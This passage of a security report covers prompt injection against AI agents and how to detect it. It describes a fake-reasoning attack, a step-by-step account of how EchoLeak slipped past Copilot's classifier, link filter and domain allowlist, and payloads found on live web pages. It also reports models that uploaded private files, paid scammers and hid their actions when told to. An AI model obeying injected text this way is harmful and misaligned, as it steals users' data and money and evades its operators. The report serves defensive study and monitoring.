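Researchers tested whether an agent is more likely to follow an injected command when the model represents it as the user's. They had an agent summarise web pages that contained the same command to upload a private file, for which they wrote 212 different framings. Some framings simply claimed that the user had written the command. The researchers grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Framings that claimed the user had written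 the command made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% on this measure.

The probe can take its reading before the model writes anything, so the response can't have affected the score. A framing could still raise the score and the success rate for separate reasons. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that the score also predicts success among framings that all present the user as the author.

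They also imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model is supposed to trust. They had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style, then put it in a user's message or a web page. The results support their explanation in several ways:

- On 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of plain requests and standard attacks. With fake reasoning added, the GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.
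- In a test with a web page and a private file, ordinary injections succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on one small model, where they reached 26%. With fake reasoning, every model tested uploaded the file in 56% to 70% of attempts.
- The reasoning didn't have to make sense. An absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, against 63% for a plausible one.
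- When the researchers rewrote the same arguments in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

The last two results most strongly suggest that the model did not weigh the fake reasoning as somebody else's argument. If it had, the reasoning's quality should have mattered more than its style.

A public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues offers some support from outside the laboratory. People attacked 13 models, and the researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by the next strategy at 4.1%. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, so it is unclear how well fake reasoning works with it on.

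The probes covered only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the largest commercial models may be better at distinguishing who wrote which text. Ye and colleagues also found that the further into the context a token was, the less the model represented it as part of the system message, and extra system labels didn't change this. A refund rule at the end of a very long system message may therefore carry less weight than one at the beginning.

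### What training on instruction ranking has achieved

OpenAI has continued to work on the instruction hierarchy its researchers proposed in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current ranking, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. The model is supposed to start with the highest-ranked instructions and narrow down the acceptable responses as it moves down the ranking. It should ignore any lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with the responses still acceptable at that point.

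The researchers retrained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret from a user who asks for it. During training, a second model kept rewriting the lower-ranked message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A short program then checked each answer and rewarded GPT-5-Mini if it had followed the rule. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

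Afterwards, 127 paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to break the original and the retrained model:

| Version | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| Retrained | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Retrained, with a second copy checking the answers | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

That is a large improvement, though general quality fell slightly. On questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, the retrained model's answers beat an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time, down from 71%.

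The results for agents are mixed. The share of injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set for agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The internal set is also fixed, whereas a real attacker can adapt. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, though more slowly if a second copy of the finished model checked the answers.

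Read literally, the ranking rule also has a gap, because it requires the model to ignore a lower-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The side task in the kettle email needn't conflict with anything, since the shop's policy allows a second refund under $100 on a recent order. OpenAI does classify tool results as untrusted, and the retrained model ignored injected commands in its tests. An operator can also make the conflict explicit, for example by adding a standing instruction that an email can never authorise a refund on an order other than the one under discussion.

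Ye and colleagues argue that existing defences mostly teach models to recognise known attacks, so new ones keep getting through. The results from OpenAI count somewhat against this, because the gains carried over to attacks and tasks that weren't part of the training. But they don't settle the question, because Guo and colleagues measured only the model's behaviour, and neither team used role probes on the retrained model to check whether it had got better at telling authors apart.

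### What is on the open web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The team first searched for well-known injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and then checked the results by hand. The team needed the last two stages because most pages with such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

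Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. One site tried to exhaust agents' resources by sending them to a page that streams endless text. Google also found a small number of injections that tried to steal data and some that tried to delete the reader's files, but most of these looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners.

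Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

In the same week, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which examines ten live pages in detail. Two of them attempt denial of service. One contains a hidden notice that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, with an instruction to write a poem about corn instead. The other imitates an internal control code of the AI company Anthropic to trigger a refusal. The payloads on the remaining pages include step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, a command to delete what may be a backup folder, and a request for a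 secret key.

Sewani takes the reuse of similar text on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. That may be right, but people also copy jokes from each other, and a poem about corn has little criminal use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

An instruction to AI systems is not always hostile. The Unit 42 article, for example, opens with an instruction for agents to treat it as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses.

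The clearest evidence of criminal intent is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), by the security company Zscaler. It describes a site posing as documentation for a software library. Hidden text told agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and gave them a payment link. Ten code repositories from the same operation pointed to similar sites. A second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems to recommend the fake site as the official one.

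Zscaler then tested its own agent on both sites, using 26 different models. Four models made the payment: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent had no spending limit, and no real money was involved. Two models misjudged the fake DeBank site, but none did when the agent also had the official site to compare. If an agent saves such a misjudgement to a knowledge base after a single visit, later searches may retrieve it.

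Zscaler overstates these results by describing them as real-world impact. The sites were real, but the agent that paid was Zscaler's own. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and the site also showed its payment options to human visitors.

None of these reports identifies an outside agent that obeyed the instructions. Unit 42 states that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking agent. A scan of web pages can't show whether an agent obeyed them, because that evidence would be in the agent's own records. The reports therefore show that people are leaving instructions for agents on the web, but controlled tests are needed to measure how often agents follow them.

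### How often attacks succeed against current models

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. AI companies publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's Claude models:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
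| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | Not given |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |

The security firm Gray Swan helped develop the benchmark, which covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. The benchmark figures come from TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 results from the February 2026 system card and later reported the coding results for Opus 4.8. Safeguards are extra checks around the model.

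Only the two benchmark rows allow a direct comparison between models. The attackers and test environments may have differed in the coding tests, so those results don't reliably show that Opus 4.8 is weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The benchmark results are consistent with Anthropic's own summary that, of the agent risks Anthropic tested, Opus 5 improved most on prompt injection.

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

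1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, with p = 0.2% and k = 15, this gives 3.0%, a little above the reported 2.0%. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, it gives practically 100% after 200 attempts, but the reported figure is 78.6%. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones, so the next attempt has a below-average chance of success. An operator therefore can't calculate the long-run risk from the single-attempt rate alone.

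The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This result probably depends partly on Anthropic's safeguards, since the article describes the model running in the company's own software. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

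The largest independent test is the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, which Gray Swan organised with AI companies and government institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts. The share that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the pattern is now more useful than the exact rates.

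The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 also depends heavily on the test. Its 0.5% in the competition includes clumsy attempts by beginners. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a set of strong attacks had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. In Anthropic's browser test, which gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

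The competition's success rates overstate a typical attacker's chances because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger who emails the shop has to guess. The rates also understate how often agents took the harmful action, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's answer also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment test in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The harmful-action rates are a better starting point for estimating how often the refund agent might pay the wrong person, because the money is lost even if the clerk notices.

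## What to log, and how data theft looks different

If the refund agent pays the wrong person, the clerk may see an ordinary answer, and the model keeps no record of the run afterwards. The operator then has only the logs from the program around the model. This program handles every model call and tool call, so it can log each step without using the model's own account. That account is unreliable because an email that changes the agent's actions can also change its explanation of them.

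### What to record at each step

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for monitoring data so that software from different companies can read the same logs. Its basic record is the span, which covers one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Tracing systems had spans for web requests and database calls but none for calling an agent (Greptime, 2026), so the project added some. The table compares the fields an operator needs with those in *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields for generative AI.

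| Field | What it helps the operator see | OpenTelemetry's version |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, including cached ones | Context that grows from step to step | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| Output tokens, and how many were reasoning | Whether a long step went into thinking or into a long tool call | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` |
| Latency of the model and of the tool | Which of the two is slow | The duration of each span |
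| Tool name and normalised arguments | The same call made again and again | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (not normalised) |
| Size of each tool result | Text that the model will reread at every later step | None |
| Source of each tool result | Whether a stranger wrote the text | None |
| Error code | Retries, and whether the failure was real | `error.type` |
| Whether the step changed anything outside the context | Refunds, deleted files, notes saved for later runs | None |
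| Outbound destinations | Where data may have gone | None |
| The user request that the step serves | Why the agent was working at all | Partly, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |

Normalising arguments means writing equivalent calls the same way. The program sorts the arguments, standardises spaces and dates, and replaces long free text with its length. Six lookups of order 1182 then match even if each contains different filler.

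Some existing fields are easy to misread. OpenTelemetry includes reasoning tokens in the output count and recommends including cached tokens in the input count, so adding them again can count them twice. Because a log may not follow that recommendation, and most of the input in the strongest *Clawdrain* attacks came from the cache, an operator should check the logged totals against the provider's bill. The error field applies only when an operation ends in an error, so it stays empty when a hostile tool puts a false error message in a reply that technically succeeded.

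The fields missing from OpenTelemetry matter more for overrides and theft than for token use. OpenTelemetry can record which data source a text came from, but not who wrote it, so a customer's delivery note would look like the shop's own data. It also has no field that separates reading from acting, so a lookup and a refund are both recorded as tool calls. The best evidence of a change is a record from the tool that made it, such as a payment number.

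OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `server.address` as the address of the AI service, so it does not show where a tool sent data. Ordinary web-request spans can record some of these destinations if the tool's code produces them. They still miss links in the agent's answer that the user's browser opens later, so the program should also extract every web address from the answer.

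A conversation ID covers everything a clerk asks in one sitting. The program can also give each request its own ID and copy it to every step taken for that request. The log then shows which request led to a step, but not whether the step was a sensible way to fulfil it.

Operators can add the missing fields under their own names, as some vendors already do. Microsoft has its own span for the verdict of a security check, which the shared list lacks. OpenTelemetry has moved the shared names to a separate repository, and they may also change, since they still have "Development" status there according to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure. Older logging libraries are supposed to keep their old format until the operator opts in to the new one, so an upgrade alone may not add a field for reasoning tokens.

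### The cost of keeping the full text

None of these fields requires the operator to store what the customer wrote. OpenTelemetry leaves out message text by default and warns that it probably contains personal information. An older version of its guidance, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, also gives the size of the data as a reason to let operators turn off recording of message text.

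A log of the full input at every step gets large because each input repeats the earlier text. For the 100-step run from the section on resource exhaustion, this log would store 5.35 million tokens, about 50 times the final context. Logging only the new text at each step avoids the repetition, as long as the program also records when it compacts the history.

A full-text log still poses a privacy problem because it is a second copy of the support inbox, and the people who can read it may include engineers and an outside monitoring company. If a customer asks the shop to delete his data, the shop has to find it in the log too. The log also contains any hostile text the agent read, so an agent that analyses the log can be attacked through it.

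But without the text, it's hard to tell why the agent made a second refund. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends keeping logs of prompts, sources and outbound traffic for investigations, with privacy protections. A reasonable compromise is to keep the numbers and sources for a long time, and the text for a few weeks in a separate store that few people can open. Keeping text only for runs that raised an alarm works only if the program holds every run's text long enough for an alarm to go off.

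For older runs, the operator can keep a fingerprint of each text, which is a short code computed from it. If the email is still in the inbox, the fingerprint shows whether it is the version the agent read. The computation should include a secret key, since anyone could otherwise fingerprint every possible order number and look for a match. The operator can also fingerprint tool descriptions, which OpenTelemetry advises against recording by default because they can be large. A changed fingerprint shows that a vendor has rewritten the description.

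### What data theft needs

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. Willison (2025) described this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warned that almost anything can carry the data out, including a request to another service, an image that loads from the web, or a link for the user to click.

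The refund agent has the first two, since it can look up any customer's order and it reads strangers' emails. It has no tool for sending messages or opening web pages, but it still has the third if the clerk's screen displays images from the web. The agent can then put an image address containing a customer's details in its answer, and the clerk's browser will send those details to whoever owns the address when it loads the image.

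Removing any one of the three stops the theft. According to UT Austin slides on running coding agents safely, the task often requires one of them, so the operator has to remove another. For example, a support agent has to read emails from strangers, but the shop can limit lookups to the sender's own orders and stop the clerk's screen from loading outside images.

These measures don't prevent an override. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave. The model may still obey the hostile text, and an agent that can't leak an address can still issue a refund or waste tokens.

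### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. An outsider could steal company data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click anything, only to use Copilot as usual. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Security got past each of Microsoft's protections:

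1. The email contained instructions phrased as if for its human recipient, and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection let it through.
2. When the employee asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material. The researchers had made this more likely by covering many common office topics in the email.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
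4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The service passed the stolen data to the researchers' server.

The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so the answer gave no hint of where the trouble came from.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, so EchoLeak is strong evidence that such a theft was possible in a major product, but not that anyone carried one out.

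Similar flaws were known before EchoLeak. Willison lists 14 cases in other products and services between April 2023 and February 2025. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one in the same Copilot, in which an email led the assistant to collect inbox data and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link for the attack to work, while EchoLeak needed no click.

It isn't clear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, but according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. That option may have arrived with Microsoft's patches, since Reddy and Gujral write that the patches reportedly introduced settings of this kind.

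Token counts would probably have been little help, because Copilot answered one question and added one image. The source and outbound fields would have been more useful. The source field would have listed an outsider's email among the material for an internal question, and the outbound field would have contained an image address with another web address inside it. A log that kept only the image address's main domain would have recorded Microsoft Teams and missed the second address, so the operator needs the full address, or at least every domain in it and the length of the rest. A full address may contain the stolen data, so it should be kept in the restricted store.

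A customer using a hosted agent may not have a record of its outbound requests. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a hidden instruction in an email made the agent send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the customer's own monitoring could both miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A company that uses a hosted agent needs to know which outbound records the provider keeps and whether customers can get them.

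### Three logs of the refund agent

Each of the following logs shows one attack. The numbers are invented, based on the same prices as before and a model that writes about 100 tokens a second. An outside vendor supplies the order lookup. The ordinary run reads 8,300 tokens, writes 300, takes 9 seconds and costs 2.9 cents.

In the token drain, the vendor's tool withholds the order record until the agent has called it five more times with long filler:

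| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds | Call | Result size and source | Outside change | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 50 | 2 | Read email | 300, customer | No | Inbox |
| 2 | 1,900 | 50 | 2 | Look up order 1182 | 200, vendor | No | Vendor |
| 3–7 | 2,150 rising to 18,950 | 4,000 each | 42 each | Look up order 1182 | 200 each, then 400, vendor | No | Vendor |
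| 8 | 23,350 | 50 | 2 | Refund order 1182, $40 | 100, payment service | Yes | Payment service |
| 9 | 23,500 | 150 | 3 | Answer | None | No | None |
| Total | 103,050 | 20,300 | 219 | | | | |

The customer gets his refund, but the run costs 61 cents, about 21 times the usual amount. The first clear sign of the attack is the number of tokens written at step 3, and the repeated call is visible by step 4.

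In the override, hidden text in the email adds a refund on another customer's order:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds | Call | Result size and source | Outside change | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 50 | 2 | Read email | 400, customer | No | Inbox |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50 | 2 | Look up order 1182 | 400, vendor | No | Vendor |
| 3 | 2,450 | 50 | 2 | Refund order 1182, $40 | 100, payment service | Yes | Payment service |
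| 4 | 2,600 | 50 | 2 | Look up order 1240 | 400, vendor | No | Vendor |
| 5 | 3,050 | 50 | 2 | Refund order 1240, $95 | 100, payment service | Yes | Payment service |
| 6 | 3,200 | 150 | 3 | Answer | None | No | None |
| Total | 14,850 | 400 | 13 | | | | |

Every size, time and destination is normal, but the new order number at step 4 and the second outside change at step 5 look wrong. They could still be legitimate if the sender had bought both items, so someone has to check who owns order 1240.

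In the data theft, hidden text makes the agent look up another customer's order and put her home address into an image link:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds | Call | Result size and source | Outside change | Outbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 50 | 2 | Read email | 400, customer | No | Inbox |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50 | 2 | Look up order 1182 | 400, vendor | No | Vendor |
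| 3 | 2,450 | 50 | 2 | Refund order 1182, $40 | 100, payment service | Yes | Payment service |
| 4 | 2,600 | 50 | 2 | Look up order 1377 | 400, vendor | No | Vendor |
| 5 | 3,050 | 200 | 4 | Answer with one image | None | No | Unknown site, through the clerk's browser |
| Total | 11,650 | 400 | 12 | | | | |

This run costs less than the one with the extra refund. The lookup at step 4 is odd, but the unknown site at step 5 is the strongest evidence. The agent never contacted that site, so it appears in the log only because the program extracts addresses from answers.

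### Which controls work against which attack

| | Resource exhaustion | Instruction override | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use up tokens, time or machine capacity | Change the agent's goal or rules | Get private information out |
| What the attacker needs | Influence over a request, a text or a tool that the agent uses | A way to get text into the context, and usually a tool worth misusing | Private data, untrusted content and a way out |
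| Does the user's task still complete? | Often, but late | Yes with an added side task, no with a replaced goal or a forced refusal | Usually |
| First field that looks wrong | Output tokens, latency or repeated arguments | Arguments or outside changes | Outbound destination |
| Control that stops it | A budget for the whole run | A limit or approval outside the model for each consequential action | Blocking unapproved destinations, including images in answers |
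| Control that does nothing | Outbound filter | Token cap | Token cap |

If the shop stops any run that would read more than 20,000 tokens, the token drain ends before its fifth step, but both of the other runs finish well below the cap. A home address takes up perhaps 20 tokens, so no cap that allows ordinary work could prevent the leak. An outbound filter blocks the unknown image site but lets the whole token drain through, because every call goes to the shop's usual vendor.

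However, a filter can stop a drain that depends on a hostile web page if the page is on an unapproved site. This may be one reason OWASP includes restricted network access among its controls for unbounded consumption, alongside timeouts and quotas. A token cap could also interrupt a thief who needs hundreds of steps to copy a large database.

The controls in the "stops it" row can fail too. EchoLeak got past a list of approved domains because one of the domains forwarded requests, so an approved service must not fetch arbitrary addresses for others. The clerk's approval works only if he reads what he approves, and permission prompts fail once people tire of them, according to the UT Austin slides. The shop could ask for approval only when a run attempts a second refund, which should be rare enough for the clerk to pay attention.

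### Mixed cases

One run can contain more than one attack. Suppose the shop gives the agent a tool that opens parcel-tracking pages. A hostile email gets the agent to open an attacker's page at step 5, with a customer's home address in the link, and then to look up the same order repeatedly until the run reaches its budget limit at step 60. Because the alarm is about cost and the log is full of repeated lookups, an operator may treat the run as only a runaway bill and miss the data theft at step 5.

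It is safer to record the cause and the harms separately, and to check the whole run for each kind of harm before closing the case:

| What the log shows | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's address leaves at step 5, then the agent repeats a lookup 55 times | Override through an email | Confidentiality and availability |
| A filter blocks an outgoing link with a customer's address in it | Override through an email | None to confidentiality, but the agent obeyed a stranger |
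| The agent retries a payment 20 times, and the payment provider confirms an outage | No attack | Availability |
| A vendor's tool demands five useless calls, and the refund is correct | Hostile or faulty tool | Availability |

The leak and the loop in the first row count as one incident with two harms, because the same email caused both. The leak should determine the incident's severity, since the shop can't get the address back. The log doesn't show whether the attacker added the loop to distract the operator or wrote careless instructions, but the classification is the same either way.

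Even when a control blocks a leak, the agent has already followed the hostile text by writing the link. The same text might also have caused a refund or a saved note that no outbound filter would catch, so a blocked leak is still worth investigating.

The vendor's tool is a borderline case of instruction override. A vendor may decide which arguments its tool needs, so requiring one more detail isn't an override. Requiring thousands of tokens of filler exceeds that authority, although the agent is still trying to complete the refund under the shop's rules. The log can show that the tool's replies caused the extra calls, but investigators need the text of those replies, and perhaps an explanation from the vendor, to tell whether the tool is hostile or badly built.

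## Detecting resource exhaustion

In the token drain from the previous section, the vendor's tool made the agent look up the same order six times, but the customer still got the right refund. A detector that checks for harmful text or wrong answers is unlikely to catch such a run, because the text is harmless and the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors of this kind against their tool attack, and the detectors flagged almost none of the attacked runs.

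### Checks that read the text

One test used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Some attack texts look like gibberish, which has a high perplexity. The researchers took the higher perplexity of the user's question and the first tool reply, and compared it with a limit set at the highest perplexity among the descriptions of harmless tools. The limit was between 39 and 94, depending on which of three models they used to measure it. The attack scored between 11 and 15. To catch it, an operator would have to cut the limit to less than a third of its value, and the paper doesn't report how many harmless texts the lower limit would flag.

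The team also asked the agent's model whether it should abort its run, and had two safety judges (models that classify text as safe or unsafe), Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the full record. Each of the three checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. They flagged the decoy problems of *OverThink* far more often, so they can detect some attacks.

A safety judge looks for harmful content, so it misses a list of numbers whose only problem is its length. The self-check probably fails because the tool presents the filler as a required part of its procedure, so the model has no reason to consider it off-task.

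Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost of the attack, but most models still completed it under tight caps because it used up whatever the cap allowed. An operator who sees only that a run reached its cap can't tell whether a large task or a malicious tool was responsible. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing runs with a baseline of ordinary behaviour instead.

### Tokens per task

The simplest check compares the tokens a run has read and written so far with the totals for ordinary runs of the same kind. The operator sets a threshold above most of those totals. One common rule takes the gap between the lower and upper quartiles and adds one and a half times that gap to the upper quartile. If a quarter of ordinary refunds use fewer than 8,000 tokens and a quarter use more than 12,000, the gap is 4,000 and the threshold is 18,000. The token drain passes this threshold at step 4, with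 20,050 tokens. A legitimate message about two orders uses about 15,000 and raises no alarm.

Other attacks increase the total much less. Chen and colleagues ran an agent on 127 test tasks, most of them in customer service, and attacked it in three ways at four strengths. These are the averages for the Qwen3.8-Flash model at full strength, with no defence:

| Attack | Tokens per task | Compared with ordinary runs |
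|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 1.0 |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 1.2 |
| Up to four additions of 128 KB to the context | 274,700 | 1.5 |
| One tool result enlarged by 512 KB | 912,800 | 5.1 |

An alarm set at twice the ordinary average would go off at 358,800 tokens. Judging by these averages, it would catch only the oversized tool result. Adding 64 KB brought the average to 285,500 tokens, so even that attack would stay below the threshold at that size. To catch the other attacks, an operator needs to look for signs of repetition or lack of progress.

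The same threshold would also suit some tasks much better than others, because ordinary consumption varies so widely:

| Kind of task | Ordinary tokens, Qwen | Ordinary tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 277,000 | 177,100 |
| Banking | 234,500 | 232,100 |
| Airline | 94,500 | 112,200 |
| Retail | 92,800 | 72,300 |
| Mock (a small practice set) | 6,100 | 5,500 |

An operator needs a separate token threshold for each kind of task and each model. An ordinary telecom task on Qwen uses slightly more tokens than the average task under the persistent-context attack. With a single threshold for all tasks, a telecom task on Qwen that needed 30% more tokens than usual would set off the alarm, while a mock task could use 58 times its usual amount without doing so. Usage also varies by model, and telecom tasks took 56% more tokens on Qwen than on DeepSeek.

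All of these figures are averages, but an alarm acts on a single run. An average of 274,700 could mean that every run grew by half, or that a few runs grew enormously and the rest stayed normal. To estimate how many attacked runs an alarm would catch and how many harmless ones it would stop, an operator needs the totals of individual runs.

A baseline also has to come from runs unaffected by an attack. If a vendor's tool has padded its replies for months, the padded runs raise the threshold that should detect them. Chen and colleagues estimated ordinary demand using only runs whose completion they had verified. An operator should rebuild the baseline after changing the model, the tools or the system message.

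### Growth from one step to the next

A running total can take several steps to reach its threshold. The growth of the model's input often shows an attack sooner, since a large tool reply appears in the very next input. *Persistent Billable State* tests a rule based on this. If p₁ is the input at the first step and Δ is the increase in input since the previous step, the rule raises an alarm when:

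Δ > A, or Δ > 2,000 and Δ / p₁ > R

An increase above A triggers the rule by itself. A smaller increase triggers it only if it is also large compared with the run's first input, and the minimum of 2,000 tokens prevents short runs from triggering it. The moderate setting uses A = 10,000 and R = 3, and the strict setting uses A = 5,000 and R = 2.

In the shop's token drain, the agent first writes the filler at step 3, so the filler and the tool's reply enter the model's input at step 4, raising it from 2,150 to 6,350 tokens. That increase of 4,200 is 2.7 times the first input of 1,550, and later lookups add about as much. The moderate rule would therefore miss the entire attack, while the strict rule would stop it before the model call at step 4. An ordinary refund never adds more than 450 tokens at a step, so the shop could safely use the strict setting or an even lower one. The paper recommends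 that operators derive their own thresholds instead of copying the experimental ones.

On 1,050 harmless runs, the moderate rule raised two false alarms, both in runs that began with a very short input. In replays of recorded attacks against four limits (growth, input size, number of tool calls and cost), the growth limit usually triggered first. Without it, the other limits took two to four steps longer to stop five of the six attack types, and the attacks consumed 4 to 15 times as much before they ended.

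A fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens also stopped all six types and raised no false alarms. But it acted at step 4.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a version of the growth rule adjusted for short first inputs, so it let through 26% of the attack's consumption instead of 5%. A ceiling that low would also be useless for an agent whose ordinary context is longer than 20,000 tokens.

Recorded attacks can't adapt to the detector, but an attacker who knows the growth threshold can stay just below it. A run constructed to do this grew by 9,999 tokens per step, one below the threshold, and the limit on input size stopped it at step 3. Using both checks makes sense because an attacker who avoids large jumps needs more steps to do the same damage and may reach another limit on the way.

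### Repeated calls and errors

The program running an agent can detect repeated tool calls by comparing each call with recent ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that sometimes got stuck repeating one call, such as trying to read a file that didn't exist. Its step limits took effect only after many repetitions, so the developers added a check that computes a short fingerprint of each call's tool name and arguments and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. This check catches a stuck agent within three repetitions.

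*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule as a formula. Read literally, the formula treats any two matching calls in the window as a loop, so it would flag a single sensible retry. The accompanying text suggests waiting for a chosen number of matches, which is more practical.

*DeLoop* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a step as a repeat only if its normalised call and its result both match those of an earlier step. In one example, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. A coding agent that rereads a file after editing it gets a new result, so that step doesn't count as a repeat.

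None of these rules would reliably catch the tool attack of Zhou and colleagues. Their tool required a number that increased with each successful call, so both the arguments and the fingerprint kept changing. Tidying spaces and dates doesn't help with this. The program has to ignore the changing arguments and compare only the tool and the object of the call, such as the order number. The table shows which calls each rule counts as repeats:

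| What has to match | File read again after an edit | Same payment fails with the same error | Hostile tool that requires a rising number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, arguments and result | No | Yes | No |
| Tool and arguments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool and object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The broadest rule catches the hostile tool but also counts more harmless calls than any other rule. An ordinary refund needs only one lookup per order, so the shop could raise an alarm at the third lookup, which comes at step 4 of the token drain. A coding agent may have good reasons to open the same file ten times, so it needs a much higher limit.

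Repeated errors need a separate count. The program removes times and request numbers from each message, then counts how often the same tool has returned the same error since it last succeeded. It also has to search for errors in replies that the log lists as successful. The limit must be low, because the attack tested by Chen and colleagues used at most four errors per task, and an alarm at the fifth would have missed it. The errors could also be spread across different tools, which is a reason to count all errors in the run as well.

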